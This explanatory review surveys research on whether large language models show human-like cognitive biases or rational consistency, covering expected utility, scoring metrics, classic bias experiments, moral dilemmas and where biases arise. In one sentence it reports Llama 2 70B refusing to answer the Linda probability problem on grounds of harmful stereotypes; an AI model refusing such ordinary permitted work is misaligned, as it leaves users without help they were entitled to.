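# Human-like biases and rational consistency in large language models

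## What human-likeness and rational consistency mean

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of human writing to predict text. Social scientists use them as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments. Many other people use them for advice or let them make decisions, such as what to buy. A model that answers as people do, including their mistakes, is a good stand-in but a worse adviser than one that avoids those mistakes.

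Researchers can make a model a better stand-in for people by showing it human behavioural data (records of what people chose, answered or did in experiments) or by training it on that data. But the model may then also pick up human errors and lose the consistency that made it useful for advice and decisions.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) raised this worry in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* after an experiment in which they gave models the first half of a person's record in an auction game and had the models play the second half. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) describe the same conflict from the other side. They write that most development aims at assistants that give normatively correct responses, whereas a faithful mimic of human behaviour has to reproduce errors and variation.

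A model can be both rational and human-like on the many questions that people answer correctly. It can also be neither. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) took formulas that economists fit to people's choices and fitted them to the choices of language models. When the choice was between money now and more money later, the models it could test were even more impatient than people, which made them neither more rational nor more human-like. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes some models' answers as "less rational and more human-like" than others', as though the two terms were opposite ends of one scale. Defining them that way would make human-likeness and rationality conflict by definition, so it matters what each term means.

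### From base model to assistant

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce an answer, the software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model therefore has a probability distribution over possible answers to a question. A researcher with access to the probabilities can see, for example, that the model gives "A" 70% and "B" 30%. Without that access, the researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

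The first and largest stage of training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to give higher probability to the tokens that come next in the training text. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If the transcript of a psychology experiment breaks off just before the participant presses a key, a base model continues with a likely key press. If it is given only a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common in text.

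Post-training is all the later training that developers use to turn a base model into a more useful one, called a post-trained model. Binz and colleagues distinguish instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, from training for reasoning, which teaches it to reach correct responses through written steps, and from training that lets it process images. Some papers call post-trained models "aligned". This causes confusion because other papers use "alignment" to mean closeness to human behaviour, and a model can be well aligned in one sense but badly aligned in the other.

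Supervised fine-tuning is one method of post-training. The developer collects example inputs, pairs each with the desired output, and adjusts the weights until the model gives those outputs high probability. The same method can train a model on correct solutions to arithmetic problems or on schoolchildren's wrong answers. Researchers on a small budget often keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter. They can remove the adapter to restore the original model.

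That property is useful because fine-tuning a model for one purpose can make it worse at others. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tuned models to reproduce the spread of human survey answers. The tuned models did well on new questions from the same domain, and their performance on other topics depended on how closely related those topics were. But they could also get worse at tasks unrelated to surveys, such as creative ones.

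In-context examples influence a model without changing its weights. The user puts the examples in the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, and the model follows their pattern. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning affects every conversation. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, describe both methods in shopping agents, models that buy things on a person's behalf. Some researchers put the customer's past choices in the prompt, and others fine-tune a model on them, which gets expensive when each customer needs a separate model. Shopping agents are hard to classify as either stand-ins or advisers, because the customer wants an agent that shares their tastes but not their mistakes, and a list of past purchases reflects both.

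### What counts as rational

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models' rationality with logic problems, familiar errors about probability, their attitude to risk and how often they defect in a prisoner's dilemma. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. "Rational" can refer to at least three standards, and whether human data makes a model "less rational" depends on which one is meant.

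One standard of rationality is accuracy on problems that have a right answer. Examples include logic puzzles and the short math problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempt people into a quick wrong answer.

Another standard is maximising expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so an 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected value of 3,200. Ross and colleagues use this standard when they write that a rational agent might treat a 10% chance of $50 as worth $5. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) go further in *Mimicry Without Understanding* and call expected-value maximisation a universal law of rational decision.

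Most decision theorists would not. The usual counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) recounts, is the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one dollar to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. A maximiser of expected value would give up any finite sum for one ticket. The orthodox repair is to replace each payoff by its utility, its worth to the chooser, and to maximise expected utility:

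EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where the p's are the probabilities and the x's the payoffs. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, the chooser is risk-averse and prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value.

Expected value still has some merit as a standard when the stakes are small. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if caution over small sums comes from the shape of the utility function, it implies absurd caution over large ones. Suppose a person who maximises expected utility would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. That person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Expected value is therefore a fair standard for a model that places many small bets for somebody, but much less clearly so for a choice about a month's income.

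The last standard is rational consistency, which means following rules that relate one answer to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry calls this a minimal account of rationality because it concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together, not what the person should want. Three such rules matter most here.

Preferences should be transitive, meaning that anyone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, should like C at least as much as A. The standard defence of this rule is the money pump argument. Suppose a person has the first two preferences but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they are willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then to pay a little to swap C for A. They end up with what they started with, minus the payment, and the cycle can repeat.

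Preferences should also satisfy the independence axiom. If a person prefers one lottery to another, they should still prefer it when each is replaced with a ticket that gives, say, a 25% chance of playing that lottery and a 75% chance of nothing. Both tickets have the same 75% chance of nothing, so it should not affect which is better.

Probabilities should also be coherent. They lie between 0 and 1, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% in one conversation and the chance of a dry day at 55% in another, its estimates are inconsistent because they add up to more than 100%. We can see this without knowing anything about the weather. Consistency is therefore a practical test where nobody knows the right answer, or where the right answer depends on what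 the user likes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a chooser can compare every pair of lotteries and satisfies transitivity, independence and a technical condition called continuity, then some utility function exists for which the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse is also true. Someone's choices between lotteries are therefore consistent if and only if some utility function fits them.

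A risk-averse chooser can be consistent without maximising expected value. If the chooser's utility is the square root of money, a sure 3,000 has utility 54.8, and an 80% chance of 4,000 has expected utility 0.8 × 63.2, or 50.6. The chooser therefore takes the sure 3,000 every time, even though the gamble's expected value is 200 higher.

Consistency alone is a weak requirement. An agent that always preferred less money to more could satisfy every one of these rules. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement or choice from a rational standard, so whether a choice is biased depends on the standard used. Turning down gambles with positive expected value is a bias if the standard is maximizing expected value, but may not be if the standard is consistency.

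### What counts as human-like

The simplest way for a model to resemble people is to match their average answer, or the answer most of them give. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can come close to the average and still match the distribution of people's answers poorly. Moon and colleagues gave ten models the questions from an unpublished 2010 survey in which Koreans said how many packets of instant noodles they would buy under twelve different promotions. Several models came fairly close to the human averages. The researchers then compared whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one has to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The best model was 1.47 from the human answers. A rule that ignored the promotions and always predicted the pooled survey answers was closer, at 0.64.

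The most common mismatch between human and model responses is in their spread. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares the averages and standard deviations of both in experiments from operations management. In one experiment, about how much stock to order, people's orders range widely while the models' orders bunch on a few values, which the paper calls "variance collapse". This is harmless for some purposes, but not for simulating a market or an electorate, where unusual people often matter most.

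Matching the whole distribution is therefore a stricter test. Human-likeness in this sense is how closely a model's distribution of responses matches that of people doing the same task, including their errors and variation. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) checks the distribution of answers to each survey question and, as a stronger test, the correlations between answers to different questions. A model could simulate the right share of people in favour of each of two policies but the wrong share in favour of both.

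Seeming human to an observer is a separate kind of human-likeness. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play a young, introverted character who used slang, and 36% of the time when its prompt was minimal. The reasons they gave had more to do with style and the flow of the conversation than with knowledge or reasoning. A perfect copy of a human would be picked half the time, so with the character prompt GPT-4.5 was better than people at seeming human. This is almost no evidence about whether it would take the gambles that people take.

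### Two ways of scoring the match

Binz and colleagues measure human-likeness by negative log-likelihood. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each human response, then average over all responses. Lower scores are better. A response to which the model assigned a probability of 100% scores 0, one at 50% scores 0.69, and one at 2% scores 3.91. The score grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the measure heavily penalizes a model that is nearly certain and wrong.

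A perfect score of zero is usually out of reach. People differ from one another, and the same person may answer differently at another time, so even a predictor given the exact human proportions cannot predict every answer with certainty. That predictor's score is the floor, the best score achievable. The floor is higher for questions on which people are evenly split than for questions on which nearly everyone agrees, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores on the same data.

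Researchers who have choice rates for many different gambles often report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the model's rates rise and fall with the human rates, even if the rates themselves are wrong. Suppose people accept three gambles 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and a model accepts them 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the negative log-likelihood is infinite because some people made choices to which the model assigned zero probability. Moon and colleagues made much the same point with an artificial predictor that always gives the average human answer for each promotion, with no variation. Its correlation with the human averages is 1.0. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a model responds to the same features of a problem as people do, but poor evidence that it could replace people.

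### A worked example

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 95 people two hypothetical choices. In the first, 80% of them chose a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, 65% of them chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

Either choice is fine by itself. Together they are inconsistent, and the proof takes three lines. Let u be any utility function. Someone who takes the sure sum has

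u(3,000) > 0.80 u(4,000) + 0.20 u(0).

Multiply both sides by 0.25:

0.25 u(3,000) > 0.20 u(4,000) + 0.05 u(0).

Now add 0.75 u(0) to both sides:

0.25 u(3,000) + 0.75 u(0) > 0.20 u(4,000) + 0.80 u(0).

The left side is the expected utility of a 25% chance of 3,000, and the right side is the expected utility of a 20% chance of 4,000. So anyone who takes the sure sum should also take the 25% chance of 3,000. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of u, so no degree of risk aversion can make the popular pair of choices consistent with expected utility.

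A mixture of cautious and bold people, each of them consistent, could not have produced these results. Leaving ties aside, a consistent person who takes the sure sum also takes the 25% chance of 3,000, and vice versa, so the two shares would be equal. But 80% took the sure sum and only 35% took the 25% chance. At least 45% of the respondents must therefore have broken the rule, and Kahneman and Tversky report that over half did. A model that matches the human distribution on both questions reproduces this gap. If it answers each question independently at the human rates, 59% of its pairs of answers will be inconsistent.

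The rule in question is independence, and not everyone accepts it. Philosophers have mostly debated a similar pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Some defend people's usual choices by saying that getting nothing after turning down a sure thing is worse than simply getting nothing, so the proof fails because it writes both as u(0). Critics reply that if we may redescribe outcomes this freely, hardly any choice could count as inconsistent. Other defenders, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, drop independence and allow a rational person to give extra weight to the worse outcomes. The standard objections, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that such people may make plans they will later refuse to carry out and may turn down free information. It is safer to call someone irrational for violating transitivity or having incoherent probabilities.

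In the first choice, the gamble has an expected value of 3,200, so taking the sure 3,000 forgoes 200. A model that takes the sure sum 80% of the time, as the human group does, has a negative log-likelihood of about 0.50 (0.80 × 0.22 + 0.20 × 1.61) on this choice and forgoes 160 on average. A model that takes the sure sum 2% of the time has a negative log-likelihood of about 3.13 (0.80 × 3.91 + 0.20 × 0.02) and forgoes 4 on average.

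| Probability of taking the sure 3,000 | Negative log-likelihood of the human choices | Expected value forgone per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | 160 |
| 60% | 0.59 | 120 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 100 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 40 |
| 2% | 3.13 | 4 |

The negative log-likelihood is lowest at 80%, while the loss in expected value keeps shrinking all the way to 0%, so no single output distribution is best on both measures for this prompt. Going from 80% to 60% reduces the loss in expected value by 40 and raises the negative log-likelihood by 0.09. Going from 20% to 2% reduces the loss by slightly less, 36, but raises the negative log-likelihood by 1.80. A model can therefore improve its expected value somewhat and still match human choices fairly well, but not if it becomes nearly certain of the higher-value option.

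Some current models almost always choose the option with the higher expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between gambles and sure amounts. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99.2% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 2.6% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less extreme, at 83.5% and 10.8%. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini took the gamble 82.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value, but also 53.6% of the time when it had the lower, so its willingness to gamble was little evidence of skill with expected value.

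The table contrasts human-likeness with expected value. It does not test consistency, because a single choice cannot be inconsistent with itself. Testing consistency requires scoring both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions. For example, a model could play one consistent person in each conversation, with 80% of these people being cautious. It would fit the human answers to the first question perfectly. But consistency would require its cautious people to take the 25% chance of 3,000 on the second question, so it would choose that option 80% of the time, while only 35% of the real respondents did. Its negative log-likelihood on that question would be 1.12, when the lowest possible value is 0.65.

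## Classic bias experiments repeated on language models

In many classic experiments on human judgement, researchers ask people two related questions and compare the answers, because a single answer cannot reveal an inconsistency. Researchers have put the same questions to language models without adding human data or training the models to do better. The results are a baseline for how human-like and how rational the models already are.

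The finance researchers Pietro Bini, Lin William Cong, Xing Huang and Lawrence Jin ran a broad set of these experiments for *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They put sixteen questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. The twelve were a large recent model, a smaller recent model and an older model from each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. They asked each model every question 100 times and treated each run as a separate participant.

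Six of the questions test preferences. One, adapted from Kahneman and Tversky, has two versions. In the first, you have just received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you have just received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, you end up with $1,500 if you take the sure option, and have an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000 if you gamble. Yet most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second. Another question is a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, followed by a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31.

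The other ten questions test beliefs. The best known describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. Another asks which hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys, one with 45 births a day or one with 15. The smaller hospital does, because small samples vary more.

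The researchers scored an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility and the laws of probability, as human-like if it was irrational in the same way as most people's answers, and otherwise as "other". This is a looser test of human-likeness than comparing a model's answers with the whole distribution of human answers, because a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score.

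### Human-like preferences, rational beliefs

The large recent models answered most of the belief questions rationally, but many of their preferences were human-like. For each model, the table counts the questions on which a clear majority of its answers fell into one category.

| Model | Preferences: human-like | Preferences: rational | Preferences: other | Beliefs: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: other |
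|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each have one belief question missing from the table because their answers to it split almost evenly.

As models became newer and larger, their answers became more human-like on questions about preferences but more rational on questions about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across the four families, the large recent models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences,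 and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. Large models differed from small ones in the same way, but the 22-point increase in human-like answers about preferences was not statistically significant.

These averages are based on few questions, especially for preferences, where one unusual item out of six can change the result a lot. The size comparison is also uncertain for OpenAI's models, because the researchers treat GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4 but had no official figure for the size of either.

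Famous belief questions have another weakness, which is that the right answers are in textbooks and so probably in the training data. A forecasting experiment avoids this problem because it uses freshly generated numbers. The models saw a chart of 40 values from the process

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, which the researchers set to zero, and ε is a random shock. The number ρ measures persistence. If it is 0, the latest value says nothing about the next one, and if it is 1, the best forecast of the next value is the latest one. The researchers estimated how persistent each model took the process to be by measuring how strongly its forecasts followed the latest value. People overestimate persistence, particularly when the true figure is low. So did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the truth when forecasting one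 step ahead.

That is good evidence that the larger models had not just memorised their rational beliefs. But the same three models overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, and also when they forecast one step ahead if the prompt told them what kind of process had produced the numbers. The same information makes no difference to people's forecasts.

The matching test for preferences is less convincing. Models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching days on the chart had high returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models' investments depend more strongly on this feature, but the regression coefficients support a weaker claim. Adding the effect for small models to the extra effect for large ones gives a slope of about +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, −0.002 for GPT-4 and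 −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this measure, only Claude 3 Opus invested more when those days had high returns, as people do. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invested less, though the effect was weaker than in their smaller versions.

### How irrational are the preferences?

Some of the preferences that the researchers scored as irrational may be rational. In the $1,500 question, gambling both times is consistent for someone who likes risk, but the researchers scored it as "other". Another question offers a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Turning down the bet was scored as the human error, but a single refusal does not violate expected utility theory. Rabin's argument about this bet applies only to someone who would refuse it at any level of wealth.

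The same problem affects the one preference question on which all four large models gave the human-like answer every time. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. A player chooses an urn to draw from and wins $20 if the ball is red, then chooses again with black as the winning colour. People tend to pick the known urn both times. If they strictly prefer it both times, their probabilities are incoherent, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn. But someone who thinks the two colours are equally likely is indifferent between the urns and can consistently pick the known one twice. The prompt did not let models say they were indifferent.

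The $1,500 question provides stronger evidence. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all switched from the sure amount to the gamble in all 100 runs, and indifference is unlikely to explain such a consistent switch. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were just as consistent on the question about waiting a day for $10. An agent with that pattern would plan to wait for the larger sum, then change its mind when the day came.

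Bini and colleagues conjecture that bigger models are more rational about beliefs because they are better at finding statistical truths in their training data, while reinforcement learning from human feedback makes their preferences more like people's. In this kind of post-training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. The conjecture cannot fully explain the results, because the researchers report that all twelve models went through such training, including the older ones whose preferences were less human-like. A simpler possibility is that text about the Linda problem usually explains the right answer, whereas text about gambles often only reports what people choose.

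Preferences may not have kept getting more human-like after 2024. As the previous section described, GPT-5.2, unlike people, nearly always chooses between a gamble and a sure amount by taking the one with the higher expected value. That experiment did not use paired questions like these, so GPT-5.2 could still be inconsistent in other ways. In legal decisions, for instance, its answers still depended on the order of the material, though less than GPT-4o's did.

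Benchmarks that combine many tests, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, can hide such a split behind an overall finding that larger models are more rational. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) instead reports a range: across 45 models and eight biases, answers fitted the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

### Prompts that ask for rational decisions

A simple way to reduce bias is to ask the model to be rational. Bini and colleagues added one sentence at the start of each prompt telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the gain on beliefs was only marginally significant. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by 3.9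 points and had no clear effect on beliefs.

The gains are small when many of the large models' answers to preference questions were human-like every time. The researchers then tried two longer prompts on three of the preference questions, and both did worse than the single sentence:

- One added a four-step procedure: list the possible levels of wealth, work out the utility of each, multiply by the probabilities and add up. Rational answers fell by about 10 points compared with the short prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant.
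- The other added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors and told the model to avoid them. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like ones rose by 20.

The researchers blame information overload. Another possible explanation for the second failure is that a detailed description of how people choose gives the model a pattern to follow, even when an instruction not to follow it comes at the end.

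The answer format may also have limited the prompts' effect. The models had to give their choice first, then their confidence, then a short explanation. They therefore answered before writing out any calculation, which made a procedure for computing expected utility of little use.

The researchers have some evidence that calculation matters. They asked the models to say whether each answer came more from intuition or analysis. The short prompt raised reports of analysis by 11 points, and answers labeled as analysis were 40 points more likely to be rational. Once the researchers controlled for these reports and for stated confidence, the effect of the prompt almost vanished. But a label that a model adds after its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer.

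Ross and colleagues had similar trouble steering GPT-4's attitude to risk. Telling it to be risk-averse, or not to be, barely changed its choices about gains, and some instructions had the opposite of the intended effect on its choices about losses. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference. One worked example shifted its choices in the intended direction, but when the researchers gave it two, one about a gain and one about a loss, it mixed them up and the effect weakened or disappeared.

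These results come from older models and from prompts that left them little or no room to work through a problem. They show that telling such models to be rational is not enough to make them consistent. They are weak evidence about models that write out long calculations before answering.

### Errors that people do not make

In 2023 Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that human-like errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test and similar puzzles appeared as models grew and then disappeared in ChatGPT. Early results like these encouraged the idea that human-like and rational are opposite ends of one scale. Later studies confirmed that large models get many such puzzles right, but they also found human-like preferences in the same models and errors that were neither human-like nor rational.

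In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models, all from 2023 or earlier, twelve reasoning tasks and ran each task ten times. They checked whether each wrong answer was the mistake that psychologists had documented in people, and usually it was not. GPT-3.5 made the human mistake in 22% of its runs, more than any other model, but it made other mistakes in 44%. GPT-4 was wrong in 19% of its runs, and only about a fifth of those errors were human-like.

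Many of the other errors were failures of basic logic. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. People tend to think that switching makes no difference, although it doubles the chance of winning. Llama 2 7B wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, but then concluded that the choice did not matter. In a task that asks which letters to turn over to check a postal rule, Google's Bard correctly worked out that it needed to check two letters but then named only one. Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 42% of its runs. It refused to answer the Linda problem, saying that the question contained harmful stereotypes.

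Three of the tasks also came in an easier version that people solve more often. The easier version helped most of the models on a task about interpreting a medical test, but it did not help on the other two. One possible reason is that the models had seen the original wording in training. Every model except Claude 2 identified the Monty Hall problem by name in at least some runs, though recognising it did not guarantee a right answer.

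A model can also be rational in one part of a task and irrational in another. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo weighted the probabilities of gains accurately, whereas people give too much weight to small probabilities. With losses, it overweighted small probabilities even more than people do. Calling GPT-4 Turbo more or less human-like would therefore be misleading without specifying whether the choices involve gains or losses.

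The large models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* also sometimes gave answers that were neither rational nor human-like. One question gives a description of a man called Jack, drawn at random from descriptions of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and asks for the probability that he is an engineer. A second version swaps the numbers. People tend to give nearly the same probability in both, because they judge by the description and neglect the numbers. Under Bayes' rule, the law for updating probabilities on evidence, the two answers should differ. The odds before reading the description are 7 to 3 in one version and 3 to 7 in the other, and the description multiplies both by the same factor, so the final odds must differ by a factor of 49/9, or about 5.4. Someone who says 90% in the first version should say about 62% in the second. Claude 3 Opus never answered rationally, but it made the human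 error in only 10 of its 100 runs, and its other 90 answers fit neither category. The other three large models answered rationally every time.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count variation between runs as a further kind of irrationality, since the same model could solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. This variation is a fault in a model used for advice, which should not give different answers to the same question about probability, but a model used to simulate a group of people should vary as the group does.

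By that measure, the large models that Bini and colleagues tested varied too little. In 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same category. A model can therefore seem like a reliable adviser because its answers are consistent, even if it repeats the same human error every time. Such a model is also a poor stand-in for a population in which some people do not make that error.

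### Moral choices

People ask language models what they ought to do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and models were more altruistic than people on these. The other thirteen set the benefits of an action against a moral rule. On these, models showed a stronger omission bias, or tendency to favour doing nothing, than people did.

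*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a PsyPost news article about the study, reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Someone who thinks breaking a moral rule is worse than letting harm happen could rationally favour inaction, but that view cannot fully explain the models' answers.

The second experiment, with 474 people, found that most models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. The people did not have this bias. For example, a model may say no when a user asks whether to report a colleague's misconduct, and no again when the user asks whether to keep quiet about it. These answers give opposite advice, so at least one must be wrong. A third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate.

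The models showed the human tendency towards omission bias more strongly than the people did. They also leaned towards answering "no", which the people did not. A model with either bias would not be a good stand-in for people or a good moral adviser.

This sensitivity to wording also makes other biases harder to measure. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up. Labels could also affect answers to the financial questions. In the $1,500 question, the sure amount is labelled "B" in both versions, and the researchers score a model as rational if it chooses the sure amount both times. A model that picked B because of its label would therefore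 be scored as rational, while one that picked A for the same reason would be placed in the "other" category. Swapping the labels in half the runs would separate a preference for an option from a preference for its label.

### Where the biases come from

Evidence is mixed on whether post-training reduces the biases that models may learn from human writing during their first stage of training. In 2024 Itzhak, Stanovsky, Rosenfeld and Belinkov reported that instruction-tuning could strengthen biases or add ones that the base model had not shown. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

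The fourth experiment by Cheung and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, but the base model and Centaur did not. This suggests that training Llama to be a good chatbot produced these two biases. It also shows that a model fine-tuned on human choices is not always more biased than the chat version.

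Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the base model's influence on biases from that of the instruction data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, using three random seeds to vary details such as the order of the training examples. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the biases came from the instructions, whereas models with the same base should be alike if the biases came from the base model.

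The researchers scored every model on 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one containing a misleading element. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74%. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic difference, a positive score means answers shifted in the direction of the human bias, and a negative score means they shifted the other way.

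Models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured similarity with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training. But 0.104 is still a loose grouping, and OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training data, so we can't tell from this experiment which features of the base models mattered.

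This is consistent with the finding that instruction-tuning brings biases out. T5's score for belief bias on valid arguments rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original fine-tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the models' scores still moved in the same direction as their base model's had with the original data. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves hidden tendencies that fine-tuning makes visible. They did not observe these tendencies directly, and a score near zero does not show that a base model is rational, because a model that answered at random would also score about zero.

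The two instruction datasets also had fairly similar purposes, since both are used to train a model to do what users ask. Training on records of psychology experiments differs much more from ordinary chat training, which may be why Centaur and the chat version of Llama had such different biases despite sharing a base model.

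## Predicting how people choose between gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how well five models predict people's choices between gambles and found that the models predicted too few mistakes. The paper first appeared online in June 2024, and the models date from that year: GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

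### The choices13k experiment

The human data came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem five times, and the data set records how often they chose each gamble. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems in which participants saw all the probabilities and received feedback.

The models had three tasks: predicting which gamble one person would choose, predicting the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and choosing a gamble themselves. In each task, the researchers sometimes asked for an immediate answer and sometimes for step-by-step reasoning first. The table shows correlations for the first task. Results for the other two were broadly similar.

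| Model | With the option of higher expected value: immediate | With the option of higher expected value: step by step | With people's choices: immediate | With people's choices: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
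| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The immediate answers were neither very rational nor very human-like. To explain them, the researchers fitted 18 mathematical theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers. According to the best-fitting theory, a mixture, GPT-4-Turbo weighted probabilities accurately most of the time but in a minority of cases gave every outcome the same weight, as if a 1% chance were as good as a 99% chance.

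When they reasoned step by step, the larger models predicted that people would nearly always choose the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that choice, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

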